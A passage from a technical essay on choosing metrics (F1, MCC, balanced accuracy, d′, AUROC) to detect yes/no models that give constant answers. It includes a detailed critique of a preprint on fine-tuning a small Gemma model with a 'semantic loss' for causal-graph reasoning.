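$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

F1 depends on which answer the tester calls positive, as Chicco and Jurman (2020) point out in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. In the example above, the same "always No" answers have an F1 of 0 with Yes as the positive class, because there are no true positives, and 0.92 with No as the positive class.

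A developer who keeps the version of a model with the best F1 during training could also end up with one that always answers Yes. If a model ignores the question and answers Yes with probability $q$, its F1 on a large test is about $2pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. This increases with $q$, so among models that ignore the question, the one that always answers Yes has the highest F1. On a balanced test it scores 0.67, while a model that answers Yes or No at random with equal probability scores 0.50.

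Macro-F1 averages the F1 for Yes and the F1 for No, so both answers count equally. It is $p/(1+p)$ for "always Yes" and $(1-p)/(2-p)$ for "always No". Neither can exceed 0.5, but no fixed value identifies a constant answer. On a balanced test both score 0.33, and in the example "always No" scores 0.46, slightly more than the coin. Some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that the two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5.

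### Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the floor

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any constant answer, whatever share of the correct answers is Yes. Youden's J rescales balanced accuracy by doubling it and subtracting 1, so it is 0 for a constant answer and 1 for a perfect model.

Neither score distinguishes a constant answer from a coin flip, because both are unrelated to the correct answers, which makes J 0. The floor is 0 for a constant answer and 0.5 for a coin flip, so it distinguishes them. It also helps detect a model that gives the same answer nearly every time. Opitz describes a similar option, the geometric mean of the class accuracies, which is 0 if either accuracy is 0.

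However, a floor of 0 does not quite prove that a model gives a constant answer, because the model could miss every Yes item and still answer Yes to some of the No items. Counting the model's Yes answers checks this directly.

A model can have a respectable overall accuracy and still be much more accurate on one class than the other. Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, tested Llama-2-13B on RTE, the two-class task from the BERT experiments, with one solved example in the prompt. Its overall accuracy was 71.5%, but its accuracies on the two classes differed by 43 points on average. Three methods of adjusting the model's probabilities reduced the gap to between 4 and 7 points. Overall accuracy rose only to about 74%, so it barely reflected how much the answers had changed.

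A high J doesn't show that a model reasons, since J only measures how well the answers match the labels. For example, the order rule has a J of 1 on a test with only forward chains.

### MCC and Cohen's kappa

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

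The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1 and does not change when the tester swaps the positive and negative classes. For a constant answer, the formula gives 0/0, because correlation with something that never varies is undefined. Chicco and Jurman set MCC to 0 in this case, because it approaches 0 when they replace the zero counts with a tiny number and let that number shrink. The software's handling of this case is worth checking, because if it returns a missing value, an average over several training runs may silently leave out the runs that gave a constant answer.

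Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what would occur by chance. If $b$ is the share of items to which the model answers Yes, then

$$\text{chance}=pb+(1-p)(1-b)$$

For "always No", $b=0$, so chance agreement is $1-p$. That is also the model's accuracy, and kappa is 0.

Both scores therefore reveal a constant answer, but for other models they depend on the proportion of Yes items in the test. The following table shows this for a model with the weak reasoner's class accuracies, 70% and 80%, at three different proportions.

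| Yes share | Majority baseline | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A kappa of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for guessing, although the model tells Yes items from No items as well as it did on the balanced test. When you compare models across test sets, a difference in MCC or kappa may reflect only a difference in the share of Yes items.

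### The dispute over the best single score

Chicco and Jurman argue that all scientific fields should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. In one of their examples, 91 of 100 items are positive and the model gives a nearly constant answer, labelling 99 as positive. It mislabels one positive and all nine negatives. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. This is a good argument against accuracy and F1, but it doesn't favour MCC over balanced accuracy, which is 0.49 here and exposes the problem just as clearly.

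The case against balanced accuracy comes from Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They derive the relation between MCC and J:

$$\text{MCC}=J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{b(1-b)}}$$

MCC is high only if the model does well on both Yes and No items and most of its answers of each kind are correct. A model with a Yes-accuracy of 0.99 and a No-accuracy of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 0.97. But if only 1% of items are Yes items, five out of six of its Yes answers are wrong and its MCC is only 0.40. These errors matter a great deal to someone who acts on the Yes answers, such as a doctor reading test results.

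It matters less for a reasoning test. Chicco and colleagues themselves say that Yes-accuracy and No-accuracy describe a classifier completely, and that when the Yes share is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore scores that depend on it. The Yes share in a generated test is usually arbitrary, because the designer chooses it or it follows from how the program draws the graphs.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reach the opposite conclusion from Chicco and his co-authors. They study language models that act as judges, giving yes/no verdicts on the outputs of other models, for example on whether a response breaks a safety rule. If a fraction $x$ of a model's responses break the rule, the judge reports a fraction

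$$y=\text{Yes-accuracy}\cdot x+(1-\text{No-accuracy})(1-x)$$

If the true rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the reported rates differ by $J\,\Delta x$. A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore halves every difference, and one that always gives the same verdict removes it. In simulations by Collot and colleagues with three candidate judges, picking the one with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not include MCC.

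In one of their examples, balanced accuracy and MCC rank two judges differently on the same data. Of 1,000 responses, 200 break the rule. Judge A finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, while judge B finds 40 and wrongly flags none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A (0.61 against 0.60), but MCC is clearly higher for B (0.41 against 0.35). The relation between MCC and J explains the reversal. B says Yes to only 4% of the responses, so $b(1-b)$ is small, which makes MCC large relative to J.

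MCC can favour a model that mostly gives one answer, which is a disadvantage when looking for a constant answer. Suppose two models take a balanced test. The first gets 60% of both kinds of item right. The second gets 20% of the Yes items and all the No items right, which means it answers No 90% of the time. J is 0.2 for both, but MCC is 0.20 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Opitz notes more generally that MCC tends to favour models with uneven answers. *Mind your prevalence!* proposes a "balanced" MCC to correct for the share of Yes items, but the example shows that MCC still depends on how often the model gives each answer when the classes are equal.

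Opitz compares the scores on five properties, including independence from the class shares and a known value for guessing. Balanced accuracy has all five, while MCC and kappa have only two. One of his objections to MCC is that an extra mistake can sometimes increase it. The derivatives of the two-class formula show that this cannot happen in yes/no tasks, and that an extra correct answer never lowers MCC.

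Opitz advises researchers to justify their choice of score and, when there are only a few classes, to report the accuracy on each. He does not single out one score as best. Of 42 papers he checked that describe shared language-processing tasks, only about 11% gave a sensible argument for the score they chose.

For yes/no tasks, the accuracy on each class is two numbers, Yes-accuracy and No-accuracy. Together with the share of test questions whose correct answer is Yes, they are enough to calculate every other score in the table. Collot and colleagues correctly object that two numbers may not show which of two judges is better, but a tester doesn't need to rank judges to detect a constant answer.

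### Separating sensitivity from bias with two numbers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, is another way to summarise the same two accuracies. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence for Yes, and that the model answers Yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for Yes items and another for No items, with the same spread but different means.

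Let $H$ be the Yes-accuracy and $F$ the share of No items to which the model answers Yes, or 1 − No-accuracy. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The first number, $d'$, measures sensitivity, which is how far apart the two bell curves are. The second, $c$, measures answer bias, which is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between them. A positive $c$ means the model leans towards No.

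For the weak reasoner, $z(0.70)=0.52$ and $z(0.20)=-0.84$, so $d'$ is 1.37 and $c$ is 0.16. It has some sensitivity and only a slight bias towards No. For the coin, $d'$ and $c$ are both 0.

If the weak reasoner's threshold rose to $c=1.5$ while $d'$ stayed the same, it would answer Yes only about 43 times on the test with 150 Yes items, and 31 of those answers would be right. Its accuracy would rise from 0.785 to 0.87, which is better than "always No", but its balanced accuracy would drop from 0.75 to 0.60 and its floor from 0.70 to 0.21. Nearly 96% of its answers would be No, so it would also count as collapsed under Deshmukh and Gupta's 95% criterion. On an uneven test, a model can thus become more accurate by moving closer to a constant answer, even if its sensitivity stays the same.

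The calculation relies on the bell-curve assumption, and a single pair of $H$ and $F$ is not enough to test it. $d'$ is also undefined when the model always gives the same answer. If $H$ and $F$ are both 0, for example, both $z$ values are minus infinity.

A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of Yes answers in each class and 1 to the number of items in each class. On an uneven test, this can produce a nonzero $d'$ for a model with no sensitivity. With 150 Yes items and 850 No items, "always No" gets a $d'$ of 0.53, because adding 0.5 raises the rate of Yes answers more in the smaller class. Making the additions proportional to the class sizes ($p$ and $2p$ for the Yes items, $1-p$ and $2(1-p)$ for the No items, where $p$ is the proportion of Yes items) brings $d'$ back to 0.

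### When there are few Yes items

Scores that weight the classes equally are only as reliable as the accuracy on the smaller class. Suppose a test of 100 items has only 15 Yes items, and a model gets 12 of them right. Its measured Yes-accuracy is $h=0.8$. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{h+\frac{k^2}{2n}\pm k\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}+\frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{k^2}{n}}$$

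with $n=15$ and $k=1.96$. This gives a range from 55% to 93%, so the model could be only a little better than a coin on Yes items, or very good. With 120 correct answers on 150 Yes items, the range would be 73% to 86%.

Other results from 15 Yes items are equally uncertain. If a model misses all 15, its floor is 0, but the interval for its Yes-accuracy still extends to 20%. Random 50/50 guessing would get ten or more of the 15 right about 15% of the time. One more correct answer on a Yes item raises accuracy on the 100-item test by 1 point but balanced accuracy by 3.3 points.

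The floor also tends to be too low, because it is the lower of two noisy numbers. On a test with 15 Yes items and 85 No items, answering by coin flip gives an average floor of about 0.44 instead of 0.5. For these reasons, any class-wise score should come with the number of Yes and No items. Chicco and colleagues likewise recommend always stating the size of the test set.

These intervals assume that the items are independent. Generated tests often include several questions about the same graph, and a model that misreads the graph may get all of them wrong. If the 15 Yes items come from three graphs with five questions each, and results within a graph have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as five independent items. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) examines the reliability of Yes-accuracy, No-accuracy and MCC for such grouped data.

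A program can generate more path questions in seconds, whereas medical researchers may wait years for more positive cases. The designer can therefore keep generating questions until there are several hundred with each answer, from many different graphs. With equal numbers of Yes and No questions, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

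## A worked case: a small Gemma model on causal graphs

Deshmukh and Gupta's May 2026 preprint is a good case to work through because its appendix gives a confusion matrix for every model on every test set. They report that ordinary fine-tuning made a small language model give the same answer to every question each time they tried it, and that an extra training term they call a semantic loss prevented this. The confusion matrices confirm that constant answers occurred, but give little support to the claim that the semantic loss prevented them.

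### Models and test sets

Deshmukh and Gupta started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters. They trained it using LoRA at rank 32 on 50,000 generated examples per task, for three epochs with a batch size of eight. Each run took 45 to 52 minutes on one modest GPU.

They compare five models:

- the untuned model, which is Gemma as Google released it;
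- the always-Yes model, tuned on path questions with cross-entropy alone;
- the mostly-No model, tuned on d-separation questions with cross-entropy alone;
- the semantic path model, tuned on path questions with the semantic loss added;
- the semantic d-separation model, tuned on d-separation questions with the semantic loss added.

The training items for path questions are chains of three to six nodes with names of one to three characters. In some, the generator reverses each arrow with probability 0.3 or 0.5. Each of five 10,000-item test sets changes one aspect of this design: longer chains (7 to 15 nodes), branching graphs, reversed arrows, shuffled statements or longer names (8 to 10 characters). A sixth set of 1,000 items, which Deshmukh and Gupta call adversarial, is meant to separate reasoning from simpler rules.

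### Two failures with very different accuracies

The always-Yes model answered Yes to all 50,000 items in the five main sets and to all 1,000 adversarial items. Its accuracy was 100% on longer chains and 0.15% on shuffled statements, and averaged 27.7%. The mostly-No model had the highest average accuracy of the five models, 73.9%, but its average F1 was only 7.6%.

Deshmukh and Gupta conclude that accuracy can hide a constant answer, as these two models show. They recommend also checking F1, precision, recall and the number of answers of each kind. Counting the answers does expose both models, but F1 misleads in the opposite direction from accuracy. The always-Yes model has the highest average F1 of the five models, 31.9%, compared with 26.8% for the semantic path model. The other failed model has the highest average accuracy.

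The preprint attributes the failures partly to models exploiting uneven labels in the test sets, but a model cannot learn the label shares of a test set it has never seen. The always-Yes model did not match those shares either, since 72% of the correct answers in the main test sets are No. The share of Yes answers in the training data could have shaped its answers instead, but the preprint does not give that figure.

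### Always No as a baseline

The next table gives accuracies calculated from the counts in the appendix. It also includes a rule that always answers No, which Deshmukh and Gupta do not use as a baseline. The Yes share of each set equals the always-Yes model's accuracy on that set.

| Test set | Yes share (%) | Always No (%) | Untuned (%) | Mostly-No model (%) | Semantic path model (%) | Semantic d-separation model (%) |
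|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | 100 | 0 | 57.2 | 18.9 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| Branching | 1.96 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| Reversed | 2.26 | 97.7 | 60.2 | 90.2 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| Shuffled | 0.15 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Long names | 34.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Average | 27.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 70.4 | 68.6 |

Always answering No averages 72.3%, more than either semantic model. The 42.7-point improvement in the preprint's abstract is the gap between the semantic path model and the always-Yes model, which scores poorly because most of the tests' answers are No. The semantic path model gained 0.3 points over the untuned model.

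The largest apparent gain is on the branching set, where accuracy rises from 2.0% for the always-Yes model to 97.9% for the semantic path model. The semantic path model answered Yes only 17 times in 10,000. One of those answers was correct, and it missed the other 195 Yes items. The untuned model answered Yes 12 times and was wrong each time. Deshmukh and Gupta describe the semantic path model's result as a breakthrough showing that it has learned complex graph structures, but they take the untuned model's almost identical behaviour as evidence of "blind" No answers.

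Their definition of collapse, more than 95% identical answers, has a similar problem. The semantic path model meets it on the branching set, where 99.8% of its answers are No. The mostly-No model answered No on 93.9% of items across the five main sets, just under the threshold. It passes 95% on three of those sets but not on longer chains (81%) or reversed arrows (92%), and on the adversarial set only 64% of its answers are No. The model leans strongly towards No, but whether it counts as collapsed depends on which items are included.

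A simple rule could also score well on the average over five sets. Answering Yes to everything in the longer-chains set and No to everything else would average 92.3%, and would only require some feature of the text that distinguishes that set from the other four. Deshmukh and Gupta set aside an earlier version of the semantic path model, partly because it did badly on branching graphs, even though it averaged 81.8%, over 11 points more than the version they chose. Without the earlier version's confusion matrices, we cannot tell whether it reasoned better or happened to answer Yes more often in the longer-chains set.

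### Compared with the untuned model

The semantic path model's answers have much the same pattern as the untuned model's.

| Test set | Yes answers, untuned | Yes answers, semantic path model | Balanced accuracy, untuned | Balanced accuracy, semantic path model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | 5,716 | 6,464 | no No items | no No items |
| Branching | 12 | 17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 3,916 | 4,264 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
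| Shuffled | 2,935 | 3,032 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Long names | 2,506 | 4,017 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Deshmukh and Gupta cite the varying number of Yes answers as a sign that the semantic path model responds to context. The untuned model's answers vary in the same way, so the variation is not evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to follow the graph.

The correct answer to every item in the longer-chains set is Yes, so a model can raise its score by answering Yes more often. The shuffled set has only 15 Yes items, of which the semantic path model got nine right and the untuned model got eight. That one item accounts for most of the difference in balanced accuracy. The 95% interval for nine out of 15 is 36% to 80%.

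On reversed chains, the semantic path model and the untuned model both performed at about chance. The semantic path model answered Yes to 4,175 of the 9,774 items whose correct answer was No, which is hard to reconcile with a model that follows the direction of the arrows. It did slightly worse than the untuned model on these items and slightly better on the items whose correct answer was Yes.

The exception is the test set with long names, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.61. With 3,436 Yes items and 6,564 No items, noise in the choice of test items would rarely produce a gap of that size. Raw accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.8% because the semantic path model answers Yes more often and most correct answers are No. The rise in balanced accuracy seems to be the best evidence that the model learned something useful, but it is small given that the model had trained on 50,000 examples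 and the test set, as described, differs from the training data only in the length of the names.

### The adversarial set

On the adversarial set, 708 of the 1,000 correct answers are Yes, so always answering Yes scores 70.8%, more than any other model. The table gives the scores from the previous section, again calculated from the counts in the appendix.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes-accuracy | No-accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC | d′ | c |
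|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.459 | 0.606 | 0.21 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Always-Yes model | 0.708 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 by convention | undefined | undefined |
| Mostly-No model | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 0.488 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| Semantic path model | 0.698 | 0.831 | 0.377 | 0.604 | 0.22 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Semantic d-separation model | 0.678 | 0.782 | 0.425 | 0.604 | 0.21 | 0.59 | −0.49 |

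The untuned model and the two semantic models have practically the same balanced accuracy. With this many items, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.03, so a difference of 0.002 is not meaningful. The semantic path model has a slightly higher $d'$ and a stronger bias towards Yes, and its No-accuracy is lower than the untuned model's. The bias probably explains most of its three-point lead over the untuned model in raw accuracy, since answering Yes more often raises the score on this test.

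Deshmukh and Gupta nevertheless describe the untuned model as relying on heuristics and the semantic models as showing "structural understanding". Their main evidence is that the semantic models answered both yes and no and that their confusion matrices have no empty cells. The same is true of the untuned model, and would be true of random guessing.

The mostly-No model scored 43%, which the preprint describes as below the random baseline for a balanced dataset. But 71% of the correct answers in this dataset are Yes, so a model that leans towards No loses accuracy even if its answers are unrelated to the questions. The model's balanced accuracy of 0.488 is consistent with no relation between its answers and the questions.

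The set is also a weaker test of reasoning than its name suggests. It has three kinds of items:

- Extended chains (40% of the set) have 7 to 12 nodes in a row. The question is whether the first causes the last, and the answer is always Yes.
- Broken chains (30%) are two or three separate chains. The question concerns nodes in different chains, and the answer is always No.
- Irrelevant-node items (30%) consist of a main chain and one to three unrelated chains. The question concerns two nodes in the main chain.

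If the broken chains supply about 300 No items, they account for nearly all of the set's 292 No items. Nearly all of the irrelevant-node items must then have the answer Yes. The answer is therefore almost always Yes when two nodes are in the same chain, and it is No when they are in different chains. A model could do very well without using the direction of the arrows, even though causal statements depend on it.

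The number of statements in the premise is an even cruder cue that would work fairly well. Extended chains contain 6 to 11 statements, while broken chains contain 2 to 9 and are usually short. If the generator draws the lengths uniformly, as the preprint describes, a rule that answers Yes whenever the premise has six or more statements would get about 88% of the Yes items and 63% of the No items right. Without using the node names, it would reach an accuracy of about 81% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, well above all five models. These figures depend on the preprint's description being accurate, but anyone with the dataset could check them in a few minutes.

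### The semantic loss is cross-entropy again

The extra term is supposed to penalise answers that contradict the causal graph. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{sem}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the answer and the weight $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.30 during training. To compute $L_{\text{sem}}$ for a path question, a program reads the graph from the premise and looks for a path between the two nodes. If there is one, the penalty is $-\ln P(\text{Yes})$. Otherwise it is $-\ln P(\text{No})$. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant inside the logarithm to avoid infinite values.)

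But the labels come from the same kind of search. The correct answer is Yes exactly when a path exists, and the generator throws out any example whose label disagrees with a second check of the graph. So the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which is the cross-entropy that training already uses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=(1+\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}$$

For example, if the correct answer is Yes and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, both terms are 0.51. With $\lambda=0.3$ the total is 0.66. Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change which predictions minimise it, so the best constant prediction is still the Yes share of the training data. The only change is that the plateau described earlier is 5% to 30% higher on the graph.

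The factor also has almost no effect on the training steps, because it cancels when Adam divides one of its running averages by the square root of the other. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) list this insensitivity to gradient scale as one of the method's advantages. *Unit Scaling* (2023) uses the same property to prove that scaled and unscaled training follow identical paths when Adam's small stabilising constant is zero.

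In this case the factor is not quite constant, because $\lambda$ grows. Three passes over 50,000 examples in batches of eight take 18,750 steps, so $\lambda$ increases by about 0.013 every 1,000 steps. At the usual settings, Adam's slower running average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The updates would therefore be about 1% larger than without the semantic loss, as if the learning rate were 1% higher.

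Deshmukh and Gupta used AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With ordinary Adam, the term that shrinks the weights is often part of the loss, so a larger cross-entropy would reduce its relative influence. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) designed AdamW to shrink the weights separately from the step based on the loss, so the factor $1+\lambda$ does not alter the balance between the two.

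### The original semantic loss

The name "semantic loss" comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which uses logical knowledge about a network's outputs without needing the correct answer. For example, if a network must choose one of ten classes, exactly one class must be correct, even for an unlabelled image. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs, treated as independent random draws, satisfy the rule.

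The semantic loss helps when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, it raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images had labels, it made almost no difference (99.3% and 99.4%). Xu and colleagues explain that a network that fits its training labels already satisfies the rule, so the semantic loss is almost always zero.

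Semantic loss can also help with full labels if the output has many parts that must fit together. In one experiment, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. The share of individual edges the network got right fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

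A single yes/no answer has no such parts. According to one of the axioms behind the original semantic loss, when a rule only fixes the value of one output, the loss must be proportional to ordinary cross-entropy. Deshmukh and Gupta's rule for path questions only sets the answer to Yes or No, so it is equivalent to a label.

Applying the original idea to yes/no questions would not prevent a constant answer either. The rule that exactly one of Yes and No is true gives a loss of $-\ln\left(q^2+(1-q)^2\right)$, where $q$ is P(Yes). This loss is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and zero at $q=1$, so a model that is certain of Yes on every question would have zero loss.

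Rules that connect several questions about the same graph would express something that separate labels don't, but a model could also satisfy them with constant answers. For example, a model that always says Yes obeys the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, and so does a model that always says No. Adding the rule that A and B cannot cause each other would penalise always saying Yes, but not always saying No. To penalise that too, the loss would have to use the fact that some statements in the premise are true, which again amounts to giving the model correct answers.

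### The d-separation results

For d-separation, the rule in the preprint appears to be the wrong way round. The question is "Are X and Y d-separated given Z?", and the label is Yes when they are. The semantic loss, as described, rewards Yes when they are not. If the training code follows the description, the loss for one item is

$$-\ln P(\text{correct})-\lambda\ln\left(1-P(\text{correct})\right)$$

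which is smallest at $P(\text{correct})=1/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.05$ that is 0.95, and at $\lambda=0.30$ it is 0.77. The extra term would not make wrong answers the best choice, but it would push a confident model to be less sure of correct ones.

The reversed rule may be a mistake in the text but not in the code. If so, the argument about path questions applies here too, and the semantic loss just repeats the cross-entropy. If the code also contains the reversed rule, the result is stranger, because the semantic d-separation model lost its bias towards No while training on a term that favoured wrong answers. That would suggest that something other than the rule's logical content kept the model from giving nearly the same answer every time.

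It is also not certain which questions the d-separation models answered in the tests. Each set has the same number of Yes items for all five models (10,000, 196, 226, 15 and 3,436 on the main sets, and 708 on the adversarial set). Separate sets of path questions and d-separation questions would hardly ever have identical counts, so all the models probably answered the same items. If so, some were tested on a type of question they had not trained on.

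In the adversarial set, it was probably the d-separation models, since every example in the preprint is a path question. The longer-chains set also seems to contain path questions, because all its answers are Yes, as they would be for questions that follow a forward chain. The branching set is harder to identify. Deshmukh and Gupta describe its graph generator as the one for d-separation, and only 2% of its answers are Yes, which would fit because the paths between two nodes in a dense graph are rarely all blocked. If the set contains d-separation questions, that might explain why the untuned model and the semantic path model both answered No to nearly everything in this set but not in the others.

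The mostly-No model's answers may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles d-separation. It could be biased towards No because it was trained on one kind of question and tested on another. Counting its Yes and No answers to new questions like those in its training data would help settle this.

### Other explanations for the recovery

The models trained with the semantic loss behaved differently from those trained without it, although the formula for path questions gives no reason to expect this. There are several possible explanations, and the preprint rules out none of them.

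The preprint reports only one model for each setting, so its results may partly reflect luck. The BERT experiments described earlier showed that the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples can determine whether a model stops giving the same answer to every question. Even a 1% change in the updates can change how a training run develops.

The pattern of failures is some evidence against luck. Of the four path models, the two with the least semantic loss failed ($\lambda=0$, and $\lambda=0.05$, with an average accuracy of 36.8%), while the other two did not ($\lambda=0.1$, and $\lambda$ rising to 0.30). If two of the four had failed at random, the chance of it being these two would have been one in six. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, especially since the versions came one after another and may have differed in other ways.

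**The training code may compute cross-entropy over every token**, as the code in the Hugging Face post did. This seems the most plausible explanation. If the text has 50 tokens, the answer then makes up only 2% of the average. Adding a semantic loss on the answer alone, with a weight between 0.05 and 0.30, would raise the answer's weight from 0.02 to between 0.07 and 0.32. Adam would not cancel this increase, because it is relative to the rest of the text. The semantic loss would then have a real effect, but computing cross-entropy on the answer token alone should work at least as well. Vashishtha and colleagues, whose training method Deshmukh and Gupta follow, chose a loss on the label alone after a preliminary comparison with the loss over all tokens. The formulas in Deshmukh and Gupta's preprint suggest that they also used the label alone, but the published notebook with their training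 code would be better evidence.

If Deshmukh and Gupta fixed the implementation errors mentioned earlier only in later versions of their code, the fixes might explain some of the difference between the models.

Training may have been too light to change the semantic path model much, since it still closely resembles the untuned model. The learning rate was 0.00002, a fifth of what Vashishtha and colleagues used to tune a much larger Llama model with LoRA. Their run also processed about 525,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 150,000 here. Undertraining would be consistent with the semantic models' weak scores, but it would not explain why the always-Yes model ended up so different from the untuned model.

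### What the two failed runs support

The always-Yes model gave the same answer 51,000 times, so a model can clearly end up giving a constant answer after ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning task. The claim that this happens in 100% of attempts without the semantic loss is based on only two reported models, one for each task, and one of them doesn't meet the preprint's own definition when its answers are pooled. If the procedure failed only a third of the time, two attempts would still both fail one time in nine. Larger models do not always fail either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Causal Axioms (Axiomatic Training)* lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose accuracy on d-separation questions rose from 51% to 82% after LoRA tuning on similar data.

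Training ten more path models with the semantic loss and ten more without it would take only about 16 hours on the GPU Deshmukh and Gupta used, at the speeds they report. Another ten could train on cross-entropy multiplied by $1+\lambda$. These should fail as often as the models with the semantic loss, according to the formula in the preprint. A clear difference would mean that the code does something that isn't in the formula.

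## Separating answer bias from sensitivity

A model that answers No to every question may still have information about the correct answers, like the earlier model whose P(Yes) was always 0.95 or 0.60. Such a model only needs a different threshold for saying Yes, while a model that ignores the question hasn't learned the task. Both get the same score when only their answers are counted, but a tester can tell them apart by the probabilities behind those answers.

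### A test on the log-odds

The test uses the logit difference $d$ from earlier, which equals the log-odds of Yes over No, $\ln(P(\text{Yes})/P(\text{No}))$. It has four steps:

1. Compute $d$ for every item in a labelled test set.
2. Plot the values for Yes items and No items as two histograms. If the model gives a constant answer, both lie on the same side of zero, but they may or may not overlap.
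3. Compute the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen Yes item has higher log-odds than a randomly chosen No item, counting ties as half.
4. Choose a new threshold on separate labelled items, apply it to the test items, and score the new answers.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on how the log-odds rank the items, so adding the same constant to every $d$ doesn't change it. It is also defined for a model that always gives the same answer, whereas $d'$ is not.

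Suppose two models each take a test with four Yes items and six No items, and both produce the same ten log-odds. The models differ only in which items got which values.

| Log-odds | Correct answer, informed model | Correct answer, uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | Yes | No |
| −0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.9 | Yes | No |
| −1.2 | No | Yes |
| −1.8 | Yes | No |
| −2.1 | No | No |
| −2.4 | No | Yes |
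| −2.6 | No | No |
| −3.0 | No | Yes |
| −3.5 | No | No |

All the log-odds are negative, so both models always answer No and score 60%. There are 24 possible pairs of one Yes item and one No item. The informed model gives the Yes item the higher log-odds in 23 of these pairs, for an AUROC of 0.96. The uninformed model does so in 12, for an AUROC of 0.5.

If other items had given a threshold of −2.0, the informed model would get nine of the ten items right and the uninformed model five. The threshold has to come from other items because choosing the best one on the test itself inflates the model's score. With the best threshold for these ten items, even the uninformed model reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

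Ten items are too few for a real test. With randomly assigned labels, an AUROC of 0.75 or more would occur about 13% of the time. For a model with no sensitivity, the standard deviation of the AUROC is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_Y+n_N+1}{12\,n_Y n_N}}$$

where $n_Y$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of Yes and No items. With 150 and 850 items this is 0.026, so values between 0.45 and 0.55 are consistent with no sensitivity.

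Like a high J, an AUROC clearly above 0.5 shows that the model's outputs depend on the input, but not that they depend on the right part of it. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the model ignores the input, since the uninformed model's log-odds vary a good deal.

Computing the AUROC separately for each test set is safer than pooling the sets. Every correct answer in Deshmukh and Gupta's longer-chains set is Yes, so the AUROC is undefined for that set. Pooling it with the other four sets would favour a model whose log-odds of Yes merely rise with the length of the premise.

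A constant answer often hides usable information, at least in prompted models. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* examined 86 combinations of model and answer words, 45 of which gave a near-constant answer. Subtracting the average log-odds of the test items rebalanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no information about the question.

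### Estimating the bias without labels

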